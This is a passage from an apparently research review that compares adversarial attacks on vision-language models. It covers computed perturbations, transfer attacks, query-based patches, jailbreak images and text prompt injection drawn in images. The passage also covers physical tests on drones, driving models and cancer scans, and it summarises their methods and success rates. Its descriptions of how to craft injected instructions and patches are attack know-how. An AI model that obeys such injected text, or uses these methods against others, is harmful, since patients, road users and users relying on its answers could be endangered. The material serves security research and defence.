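|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 2 pairs |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 0 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.756% | 2 pairs |

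The attack changed the wording of the answer in about two thirds of all pairs, but the judge found a trace of the chosen content in only 50 of them. Of these, 31 had only a loosely related theme, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the target was the claim about the election. Another 17 had related vocabulary, and two had the phrase or a close variant.

### What the averages hide

The wording changed in 66.4% of pairs overall. Three models changed their wording almost every time, but BLIP-2, which accounts for exactly a third of the pairs, never did. Without BLIP-2, the wording changed in 99.5% of pairs, and the judge found a trace of the chosen content in 1.1%.

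BLIP-2's shrinking share of the group also explains why disruption seemed to rise when the first stage used more models, from 50.0% with two to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. If BLIP-2 never changes its answer and the other models always do, the expected rates are 50%, 66.7% and 75%. Liu and Lao take the increase to mean that a larger group widens the attack's reach, but it doesn't show whether adding models strengthened the attack.

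Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and delivery as roughly 90-fold. That is about right for changes in wording (66.4 / 0.756 ≈ 88), but at one point they give the same ratio for the judge's figure of 46.6%, when it should be about 62. The judge's figure is the better measure of harm to the user because it leaves out mere rewording. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed every time, but the judge found a substantial change in content only 56.2% of the time.

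Even the judge's figure may include changes that did not need the attack's computed pattern. The models did not choose their words at random, so chance variation between runs can't explain the differences. But any visible noise can make a small model describe a picture differently, and Liu and Lao report no comparison with random noise of the same strength.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Liu and Lao say they checked it against a "human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The two models agreed fairly well on delivery, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person would be. DeepSeek missed some traces that Claude found. But even three times as many traces would come to only 2.3% of pairs, so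 the gap doesn't depend on the judge being very accurate.

### The bill and the code screenshot

One of the 17 pairs with related vocabulary came from the scanned bill. DeepSeek-VL correctly described the clean copy as a shipping bill from Zertron Corporation. It described the altered copy as a payment receipt from "ZTEHAN CORPORATION" and listed an account number, a bank name, a branch and an account holder's name. None of these details were in its description of the clean bill, and Liu and Lao classify them as hallucinated.

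The attacker's phrase was a request for the user's card number. Liu and Lao count the answer as a partial delivery because an account number belongs to the same category as a card number. But the model did not ask the user for anything. To the user, this is a hallucination about a bill, and disruption alone may have caused it. A model that can't read a bill properly is quite likely to guess that it contains bank details. It would help to know how often the model invented bank details when the attacker's phrase was about something else, such as the election.

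The two outputs closest to the attacker's target both came from the code screenshot. The target was an invitation to visit www.example.com, and the user asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract all the text. The model transcribed the code from the clean image, but when given the altered image, it described what looked like a web browser and wrote out the address. The published answer contains the address but not the word "visit", so it would have failed the exact-match test that Bailey and colleagues used on LLaVA.

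Liu and Lao conclude that delivery works best on documents and screenshots, where a web address or account number would not look out of place. The strongest cases support this, but the judge found traces at nearly the same rate in both groups: 29 of the 3,780 pairs for the bill and screenshots (0.77%) and 21 of the 2,835 pairs for the photographs (0.74%). It found none for the chat screenshot.

Liu and Lao also uploaded the altered code screenshot to GPT-4o by hand. The model noted some distortion, transcribed the code correctly and did not mention the address. They tried this only once and did not keep the transcript.

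### Why other attacks deliver the chosen text so much more often

A delivery rate below 1% seems to contradict the experiments in which attackers dictated whole sentences. The main difference is whether the attacker computed the final picture directly on the model under attack:

| Study | Model | Budget | Final picture computed on that model | Chosen text delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA | 4/255 | Yes | 94% |
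| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo | 4/255 | Yes | 83.8% to 100% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Four open models | At most 16/255 | Yes | About 90% |
| Liu and Lao | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16/255 | No | 0.09% |

Bailey and colleagues reached success rates of 94% to 100% at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and above by directly optimizing the image that LLaVA would receive. *VisInject* optimized only the first-stage image. It then used AnyAttack to generate a new pattern from that image's CLIP vectors, but did not optimize the result to make the target phrase more likely.

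AnyAttack learned to imitate what a picture shows, not to preserve a sentence. The first-stage image may have depended on fine details that affected the models' language parts but hardly changed the image's CLIP vectors, and AnyAttack would lose such details. This explanation fits the traces that appeared, which tended to keep the general category but lose the wording. In one answer, the model gave an email address for a logistics company instead of the attacker's.

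The low delivery rate therefore applies to this two-stage attack and can't be taken as a limit on full-image perturbations in general. The attack delivered its phrase twice in 2,205 attempts, but Liu and Lao could have reported a 100% success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-3B if they had counted every changed answer as a success.

### Did BLIP-2 resist the attack?

BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs, even though every first-stage computation included BLIP-2. Liu and Lao suggest three possible causes, starting with the one they think most important:

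- AnyAttack may have removed the part of the signal that affected BLIP-2, because its patterns suit models with a different design.
- BLIP-2 takes smaller pictures, so the software halved the width and height of each altered picture, which blurred the pattern. BLIP-2's connector then reduced the picture to 32 vectors.
- In the first stage, BLIP-2's gradients may have been weaker than those of the other models, so the computation mostly ignored it.

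They tested none of these. They do, however, suggest that narrow connectors like BLIP-2's might protect other models at no extra training cost.

Luo and colleagues' successful attack on BLIP-2, at the same budget of 16/255, is evidence against that idea. Guesmi and Shafique also hid objects from a version of BLIP-2 in 95% of ImageNet pictures and 92% of COCO pictures. They used a much larger budget, about 51/255, but the altered information still had to pass through the narrow connector.

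Liu and Lao mention a simpler explanation only in an appendix. BLIP-2 repeated the question instead of answering it, for both clean and altered pictures. A model that does this will give the same output for any picture, so its 0% may not reflect resistance.

The number of stored judgements suggests that BLIP-2 repeated the question nearly every time. Liu and Lao stored 4,475 judgements, one for each distinct combination of target phrase, question and pair of answers. The other three models account for 4,410 pairs. If BLIP-2 had always repeated the question, its pairs would have added only 105 combinations (7 phrases × 15 questions), for a total of at most 4,515. If it had described each of the seven pictures differently, it would have added at least 735, for a total of up to 5,145.

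Liu and Lao propose giving BLIP-2 the first-stage image directly to test whether AnyAttack removed the signal. That test would be informative only if BLIP-2 first gave real descriptions of the clean pictures, which might require rewording the questions.

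## What does each attack require of the attacker?

An attacker who computes an image to corrupt the target's answer needs a model to compute it on. The target's own weights work best, but another model's weights or a large number of the target's answers can sometimes work too. An attacker who writes an instruction needs none of these, but the attack fails if the target can't read the text or doesn't act on it.

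### Computing with the target's weights

An attacker who uses gradients has to run the image through the model repeatedly, each time computing how changes to each pixel would affect the output. Larger models need more memory and computation for this. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of a 72-billion-parameter model alone take up 144 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H100, an expensive data-centre processor.

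The vision encoder is much smaller than the rest of the model, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. Running the attack through the whole of Qwen2.5-VL took more than 20 minutes on an H100 and still failed to produce a working image, while running it through the encoder alone took about 100 seconds. On the two models where the researchers measured memory, the encoder attack used 13% to 16% of the H100's 80 GB, compared with 44% to 47% for the whole model. The encoder attack could therefore run on a good consumer graphics card.

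However, an attacker who works only on the encoder has less control over the answer. The researchers paired 1,000 photographs at random and tried to make each model describe one as the other, for example describing a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. With budgets from about 13/255 to 51/255, this worked 41% to 47% of the time on Granite-Vision but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. When any wrong description counted as a success, the attack worked at least 93% of the time on all four models.

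The attack also takes some programming skill, because models give access to their internal vectors in different ways and the researchers had to adapt their code to each one. They suggest that an attacker could compute images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder. This is plausible, but they attacked each model through its own encoder and left testing this transfer to future work.

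### Jailbreak images rarely work on other models

Most attackers don't have the weights of a commercial model, so they need an image that transfers from an open one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models. Each image always jailbroke the model it was computed on, even for harmful requests not used to compute it. It had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

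Schaeffer and colleagues computed each image against a group of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight and took about as many steps to compute as an image for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers then looked for conditions under which the attack would transfer. They took four models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. An image computed on one of them raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. These are Claude 3 Opus's scores for how harmful and how useful the answers were, not success rates. Training the same model further also weakened the attack. An image computed after the first of three passes through the training data scored only about 40% by the end of the third, compared with 30% without an attack.

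Images made to attack eight close relatives of the target model transferred strongly to the target in most cases. But an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a company's private model, and even with them, an update to that model might stop the image from working.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, had the same difficulty transferring attacks from Chameleon, a model that turns pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Images computed on the 7-billion-parameter version never jailbroke the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, the images raised the rate of unsafe answers only from 8.8% to 10.0%. Patches that Aichberger and colleagues computed for screenshots also failed to transfer to models they had not used to compute them.

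These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, whose pictures made other models' answers more toxic, because Schaeffer and colleagues set a harder standard. An answer had to be both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions, so an insult would not count. They also say they are not claiming that transferable jailbreaks don't exist, only that a serious effort mostly failed to find them.

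### Making a closed model misdescribe a picture

Transfer works much better when the attacker only wants to change what a picture appears to show. The attacker adds a faint pattern that brings the picture's vectors close to those of a target picture, as in the attack that turned a tank into an ambulance. Here, though, the vectors come from open encoders instead of the model under attack.

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) did most of the computing in advance. They used three data-centre processors to train a network that produces a pattern for any target picture. The training data was LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. The network's weights are public, and Liu and Lao used them without further training, so each new photograph took almost no computing.

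Zhang and colleagues tested 100 target pictures on two commercial models. They showed each model an altered picture with a text about the target and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the text at least partially relevant in 31% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38%. The test is loose because the models did not have to describe the target themselves.

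Newer methods have raised these rates considerably. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on M-Attack, an earlier method that compares cropped views of the altered picture and the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the gradients from one crop to the next had almost nothing in common, even when the crops overlapped heavily, partly because even a small shift puts different pixels in each of the encoder's square regions. Averaging the gradients over several crops keeps the changes that help in all of them.

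Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, instead look for the parts of the image that most affect the target's answers. They hide different regions, observe how a model's answers change, and concentrate the pattern on the regions with the largest effect. The model they observe can be the target itself or an open model in its place.

The table shows results on 100 pairs of pictures with a budget of 16/255. None of these attacks queried the target before the final test.

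| Study | Target model | Counted as a success | Answer contained all the target's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 93% | 19% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 16% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 10% |

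An attacker with no access to a leading commercial model can often make it misdescribe a picture, but the descriptions are usually only roughly what the attacker wanted. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count a success when the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered and target pictures is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target showed a red bus outside a station, a description of some other vehicle on a street might pass. Under the stricter keyword test, success rates are between 10% and 48%.

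Querying the target model 121 times per picture raised Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's success rates by only four to six percentage points, because the answers of an open model, Qwen3-VL, identified the important regions nearly as well. Without guidance from either model, success fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

An attacker can't easily predict which models will be vulnerable. M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's experiment, but 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. With OpenAI's models, the older one had the higher rate, at 96% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-6 Astra. The two teams used different open encoders, target pictures and judges, so these figures don't show whether newer models are safer. AnyAttack's rates also varied, from 5% to 31% across the six models in the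 table.

Attacks generally succeed less often when they are transferred to another model. *ADVEDM* (2025) reports that the success rates of its two methods fell by about 20% and 30% between models with a known encoder and commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses several open models and varied versions of the picture against commercial targets, because simple transfer worked less well on them. The pattern also has to be fairly strong to transfer. With a budget of 4/255, every transfer attack that Zhao and colleagues tested was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, although white-box attacks on LLaVA worked well with the same budget.

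The contrast with jailbreaks probably arises because encoders trained on captioned pictures identify largely the same content in a picture. If several encoders misidentify an image, another may well misidentify it too. The details that push a language model towards one particular sentence, or past a refusal, probably depend much more on that model's weights.

### Finding a patch from answers alone

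An attacker can also work without gradients, by trying changes and keeping those that bring the answer closer to the goal. HardPatch, a method by Ai and colleagues, does this with patches. It divides the picture into 49 regions and blacks out each in turn to find which affects the answer most. It then replaces that region with noise and adjusts the noise through repeated queries. If that is not enough, it adds more patches, up to four in total, which together cover about 8% of the picture.

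This attack requires only the model's answers, which any customer can see. However, the published results don't show how often the attacker's chosen answer appears. Ai and colleagues define a targeted attack as successful only if the answer matches the chosen text exactly, but they report how similar the two are in meaning. When the chosen text was "Unknown", answers from four open models scored between 0.80 and 0.88. These scores are not success rates, since even answers for clean pictures scored between 0.37 and 0.52.

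The computed patches raised the similarity to about 0.85, while blacking out the same regions left it at about 0.47, so the patches did more than hide part of the picture. On two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, the scores were 0.76 and 0.77, just below Ai and colleagues' threshold for success of 0.8.

The number of queries the attack needs is unclear. Ai and colleagues list settings of 100 rounds of adjustment per patch with 200 trial changes in each, which comes to 20,000 queries for one patch and up to 80,000 for four. Yet their cost table gives only 100 to 300 queries in total. A few hundred queries might look like ordinary use, but tens of thousands for one picture would be expensive and could alert the provider. At their reported tenth of a second per query, 20,000 queries would take more than half an hour, but they give an average time of 2.4 minutes. They acknowledge that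 strict query limits or high prices would be a problem for the method.

Bailey and colleagues investigated patch attacks on large vision-language models in 2023, and Lu and colleagues did so in 2024, although Ai and colleagues write that nobody had done this before HardPatch. Their own results compare HardPatch with Lu and colleagues' attack, which they list as a patch-based method. HardPatch may still be the first patch attack on these models that requires the attacker to see only the model's answers.

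### A written instruction needs a model that follows it

An attacker who writes an instruction avoids nearly all of this computation, but it still matters which model receives the instruction.

Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested models on pictures of a tiger with instructions written on them. One instruction was to give a greeting instead of a description, and another was to act as though the tiger were a cat. Every model could read the text when asked, but PaliGemma, MiniGPT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL and versions of LLaVA with up to 32 billion parameters followed neither instruction. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Max gave the greeting but did not pretend to see a cat. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both instructions.

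Zhu concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. The evidence is only a few pictures of one animal, and the larger models also differed from the smaller ones in their training. In Cao and colleagues' tests, however, a wrong word in the middle of a picture misled LLaVA-1.5 far more often than GPT-4o. A weaker model may therefore be easier to mislead with a label but harder to control with an instruction, though no study cited here has compared the two attacks on the same models and pictures.

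A model may also read an instruction and refuse it. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested text in images on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, using 12 text sizes and ten kinds of visual change. Attacks succeeded more often when the vectors for the drawn text were close to those for the same words as typed text, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93, but even legible text failed when the model's safety training made it refuse. A related study, *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), found that vulnerability varied so much between models that no single defence would suit them all.

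Refusal is the biggest obstacle for attackers who want toxic output. Safety training gives the model little reason to refuse a harmless-looking request, such as one for the wrong dog breed, but it teaches the model to refuse requests for abusive text, whether they are typed or drawn in an image. An attacker with white-box access can avoid this refusal by using an image that contains no request but makes the first abusive words more likely.

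### Faint text and transferred pixels on 500 photographs

Zhu also compared in-image text injection with computed images on the same task. LLaVA-Next-72B had to identify the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, choosing from one correct answer and three wrong ones. Without an attack, it was right 91.0% of the time. Zhu picked one of the wrong breeds at random as the answer the attack was meant to produce.

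For the text attack, Zhu added an instruction to name that breed. The letters had to stay within the same perturbation budget as the computed images, so they differed only slightly in brightness from the background. This limit is unusual for text, and it makes the comparison with full-image perturbations fairer.

Computing the images directly on a model this large would have taken too much processing power, so Zhu used a related LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and the same vision encoder. One method computed an image that would make the smaller model name the wrong breed. The other used only the encoder and moved the image's vectors towards the average for that breed.

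The table gives the best result for each type of attack. For the transferred pixels, the figures for a chosen breed come from the encoder method, and the figures for any wrong answer come from the method that used the whole smaller model.

| Budget | Faint text: chosen breed | Faint text: any wrong answer | Transferred pixels: chosen breed | Transferred pixels: any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
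| 8/255 | 37.6% | 41.2% | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 11.8% | 32.6% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 77.0% | 12.6% | 46.2% |

At 16/255, the text made the model give the attacker's chosen breed on 327 of the 500 photographs, compared with 59 for the best pixel attack. When the text caused an error, the model nearly always gave the breed named in the text. The pixel attacks caused many errors that were useless to an attacker who wanted a particular answer.

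The pixel figures in the table also come from a relaxed version of the attack that requires more access than an outsider normally has. LLaVA-Next resizes and divides each picture before passing it to the encoder, and Zhu altered the picture after this preparation. An outsider normally controls only the uploaded file. When Zhu altered the file itself, using a rewritten copy of the preparation code that may not have matched the original exactly, the best pixel result at 16/255 fell from 11.8% to 4.8%. The model made errors on 9.0% of pictures without any attack. If these were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, about 3% of pictures would match the chosen breed by chance, so the realistic attack added only about two percentage points.

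Zhu tried 15 combinations of text size and number of repetitions at each budget and reported the best, which raises the figures for text attacks. At 16/255, the results ranged from 6.8%, when the text was too small to read easily, to 65.4%, with a median of 49.8%. An attacker who can't test the settings in advance might do no better than the median. But selection doesn't explain the whole gap between text and pixel attacks, since 14 of the 15 combinations beat the best pixel attack.

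The choice of model is a bigger problem because it favoured the text attack. Zhu used LLaVA-Next-72B because it was the only open model that had followed the written greeting instruction in the tiger test. On a smaller model, the text attack might well have failed, and it would have been practical to compute images directly on the target.

The pixel attack was also weak by current standards. Each image was generated using one related model, whereas Zhao and colleagues use several encoders and reach success rates of at least 60% on newer commercial models. Their success criterion is much looser than naming one breed out of four, so their rates can't be compared with Zhu's. But a stronger transfer attack might have narrowed the gap.

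One attack changed pixels across the whole picture and the other added text that had to be faint, so neither used an adversarial patch. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a conspicuous computed pattern would do better or worse than conspicuous writing. A limited search of research papers found no test that places adversarial patches and readable instructions in the same pictures on a current model. Such a test would need to give both attacks the same area of the picture, the same question and the same attacker-chosen answer, and to report results with and without access to the target model's weights.

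### Why computed images did better than computed text

Bailey and colleagues found in 2023 that image attacks worked better than text attacks on LLaVA. They had the model's weights, and their text attack used a computed string instead of a readable instruction, which may be why their result looks like the opposite of Zhu's.

Gradients are better suited to pixels than to tokens because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and expect a slightly different result, but has to replace a token entirely. Rando and colleagues estimated that text attacks on Chameleon needed nearly three times as much computing as image attacks, even though the text attacks changed only 20 tokens and each image supplied 1,024. The text attacks ran the model on hundreds of candidate strings at every step. The images jailbroke the model on 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 63.8% for the text.

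That result required modifying the model as well as having its weights. Chameleon converts each part of a picture to the nearest token in its vocabulary, and this rounding leaves no usable gradient. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the conversion smoothly, and the 71.3% applies to a model with this network in place. When they restored the normal conversion, success fell to 47.5% for one kind of image and to zero for the other. The computed text therefore did better than the images on an unmodified Chameleon.

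The strings also transferred better than the images. One string computed on Chameleon raised LLaVA-1.6's rate of unsafe answers from 8.8% to 41.3%, while the images hardly changed it. Another string, computed from a larger set of requests, did not raise the rate, which was 7.5%.

The two findings are therefore compatible. An attacker with white-box access can usually search for effective pixels more easily than for effective tokens. An attacker without it can still write a plain sentence, which needs no search, and Zhu's text had this advantage. If Zhu had been able to compute images on LLaVA-Next-72B itself, the images would probably have done far better than 11.8%, given how often such images made smaller models output whole sentences chosen by the attacker.

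### Control over what the model receives

To use a full-image perturbation, an attacker must control the digital file. The perturbation must also survive the software's processing of the image, and Zhu's results show how much less effective the attack can be when the attacker has to work from the original file. The attack is easiest for a user trying to get past a provider's safeguards, or for someone who publishes pictures online.

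An adversarial patch needs to cover only part of the picture, though a much larger part if the attacker can't fix its position. HardPatch chooses the patch regions separately for each picture, so the attacker must already have the picture and be able to edit it. Ai and colleagues also tried using the same patches on all pictures, which took more queries and gave weaker results.

An attacker can put text anywhere in an image where the model can read it, whereas a fixed patch has to cover particular pixels. If the target reads web pages or email, the attacker doesn't need an image.

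A third-party attacker also has to plan for a question that someone else will ask. The attacker can write an instruction telling the model to ignore the question or, with a model to run computations on, optimize an image for its average effect across many questions. A misleading label or a changed object works only if the user asks about the thing it misrepresents.

Anyone can test a written attack on a public model through its ordinary interface, see what fails and reword it. This takes patience more than technical skill. Zhu points out that it is much harder to know which wording will work without knowing which model the victim uses. The same uncertainty affects computed images, and preparing a new one takes more work than rewriting a sentence.

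### The requirements side by side

| Attack | Access to the target | Computing | Technical skill | Control over the image | Dependence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or full-image perturbation computed on the target | Weights of the model or its encoder | High for a large model, much lower for its encoder | High | A region for a patch, the whole file for a perturbation | Very high, especially for jailbreaks |
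| Full-image perturbation transferred from open encoders | None | Moderate, or very low with a ready-made network | High, or moderate with published code | The whole file | Varies widely between models |
| HardPatch | Answers only | 100 to 300 queries as reported, up to about 80,000 by its settings | Moderate | Up to four regions of a known picture | High, with a new search for each model |
| In-image text injection | None, though test queries help | Almost none | Low | A legible area | The model must read the text and follow it |
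| Text injection in a page or email | None, though test queries help | Almost none | Low | No image needed | The model must follow the text |

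## Have these attacks worked on roads, in hospitals and in software?

Researchers have used images to make vision-language models give dangerous answers about roads, tumours and computer screens. Most of these tests used simulators or stored images, though a few used a physical robot or a publicly available product. None of the works discussed here documents a real attack in which someone used an image to harm people who relied on a model.

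### Written signs for drones and cars

In some experimental robots, a vision-language model chooses the next action. The model writes a command such as "stop" based on a camera image, and other software carries it out, so a corrupted command can move a vehicle.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a written sign could control the command. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or alter its camera feed, but can put up a sign, knows the developer's instructions to the model and can query the model beforehand. The attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see, so the sign has to work across a set of pictures:

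π̂ = the sign π that gets the attacker's chosen answer from M( g(xᵢ, π), q ) on the most pictures xᵢ

Here g adds the sign to picture xᵢ, q is the text the vehicle's software sends to the model M, and π covers the sign's wording and colours. The search needs only the model's answers. The sign's colours mattered as well as its wording. In one street scene, GPT-4o did not follow a sign telling the car to go ahead, but followed a sign with the same wording in slightly different colours.

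Burbano and colleagues first ran three digital tests. A drone had to choose between a crowded roof and an empty one in pictures from the driving simulator CARLA. A driving system called DriveLM chose actions for real street photographs with digitally added signs. A tracking system called CloudTrack looked for a police car in simulated streets where the attacker had put words on an ordinary car. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures not used to design the signs.

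| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 95.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5, a small open model, often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points in the driving test. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better ability to read text. This agrees with Zhu's finding that only the more capable models followed instructions drawn on a picture of a tiger. However, the words that worked best, those on the ordinary car, were a misleading label rather than an instruction.

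A sign designed for one view works less well in others. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each roof picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 84.4% of those pictures but only 48.4% of new ones. Designing signs for many pictures at once raised the rate on new pictures to 71.4% but lowered it on the original pictures to 68.1%.

They also ran a simulated flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof instead of the debris-covered one next to it. After they put a sign on the debris-covered roof labeling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height, viewing angle and the light changed during the flight.

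The physical test used a small robot car with a camera. A second robot stood in its path, so the right command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues printed a sign with an instruction to proceed and placed it either on the second robot or to one side. They varied the lighting and the positions of the robot and the sign.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the second robot | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
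| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These rates appear to count the commands the models gave for photographs of the scene, not actual collisions. They are still good evidence that a printed sign can work when a real camera photographs it in real light. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed anyway because the sign suggested this was safe.

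### Computed patches on simulated roads

Burbano and colleagues also tried an adversarial patch on the roof task, using white-box access to LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image made the model choose the wrong roof in 10% of trials, and one covering 64% did so in 40%. They conclude that patches are impractical for this task because nobody could put up a pattern that fills most of a drone's view. But the success rates they report for signs are for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, so part of the gap between patches and signs may come from the difference in models.

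A later study, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), found patches far more effective. It tested three driving models entirely in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch one metre square in a bus shelter's advertising panel was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards the pedestrian. In the other, a car drove along a highway at 85 km/h, and a patch two metres wide on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

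The attack needed only the models' answers. Fernandez and colleagues checked single camera frames, taken half a second apart, and counted how many led the model to recommend the attacker's chosen action. They also searched the model's descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing".

| Model | Unsafe action, no patch | Unsafe action at crossing, with patch | Unsafe action on highway, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
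|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The models usually produced fluent descriptions that left out the danger. Dolphins, for example, described the road ahead as clear. The word search is a rough test, though, because it would count a description of an empty crossing as a mention of a pedestrian.

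These success rates are surprisingly high for such small patches. When the car was ten metres from the crossing, the patch took up only 5–7% of the width of the camera's view. If the software shrank the whole view to the 336-pixel width that Dolphins accepts, the patch was 17 to 24 pixels wide, less than twice the width of one of the encoder's square regions. Bailey and colleagues' movable patches had to cover half the picture to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. Making a model recommend one wrong action is much easier than making it produce an exact sentence, but Burbano and colleagues' patches also had an easy target and did far worse.

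It is also unclear how much the attack depended on access to each model, because Fernandez and colleagues name only Dolphins as the model they queried while computing the patches. The results would show unusually strong transfer if the team reused those patches on the other two models, but wouldn't measure transfer if it computed new patches for each model.

Infrared cameras are useful in the dark, when ordinary cameras record little. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked ten models adapted to infrared images, using white-box access and a separate grey patch for each picture. The test was purely digital, and its 300 images were ordinary photographs that software had converted to look infrared.

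The patches covered about 5% of the picture and made the models report a giraffe, as intended, in 86% to 100% of cases. Four of the ten models only choose a label, but the six that write text had the same range, from 86% for BLIP-2 to 100% for two versions of LLaVA. The LLaVA models were the easiest targets, because the patch only had to change their answer from no to yes when they were asked whether there was a giraffe. Plain grey patches and random ones of the same size never made the three models used for comparison report a giraffe, so covering part of the picture was not enough to cause the error.

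These results don't show that someone could fool an infrared camera. The camera records heat, so a printed grey pattern would not appear in the same shades of grey. Hu and colleagues do not claim that their patches work in the physical world or on other models.

### Distance, angle, lighting and motion

A patch loses detail as the camera moves away, because several of its printed squares fall within a single pixel. In the CARLA study, the attack failed beyond 30 metres, where the patch was too small, and mostly failed within five metres, where the view was distorted. It worked best between 10 and 25 metres, the range in which a car has to decide whether to brake. At 15 metres, the crossing patch succeeded in 88.9% of frames on Dolphins.

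Letters also become unreadable at a distance, but large letters are simple shapes that stay readable even when quite blurred, and models learn to read words at many sizes and angles. This probably explains why the sign on the simulated roof kept working as the drone descended. Burbano and colleagues varied several conditions together, so their results don't show the distance or angle at which a sign would stop working.

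The evidence on lighting is better for signs than for patches. The printed signs worked on the robot car in a mixture of good and poor light. Fernandez and colleagues allowed for brightness changes of only 10% when computing their patches, and did not test them in print. Sun glare, rain on a lens or headlights at night could change a patch's colours by much more than that.

Fernandez and colleagues argue that it would not help for a vehicle's software to ignore commands that appear in only one or two frames, because the wrong recommendations lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. However, two of their highway results conflict unless the car slowed down. At 85 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres in the half-second between frames, so LeapVAD's 7.8 wrong frames would span about 80 metres, but the study reports that the attack failed beyond 30 metres.

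### Instructions printed in medical images

A hospital may receive scans from outside clinics and send them to a commercial model for interpretation. Someone who can alter a scan on the way could add an instruction to it without access to the model.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this in a simulated scenario, using real images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients. There were three cases each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. The instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. The researchers put it in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before. This table combines all three:

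| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

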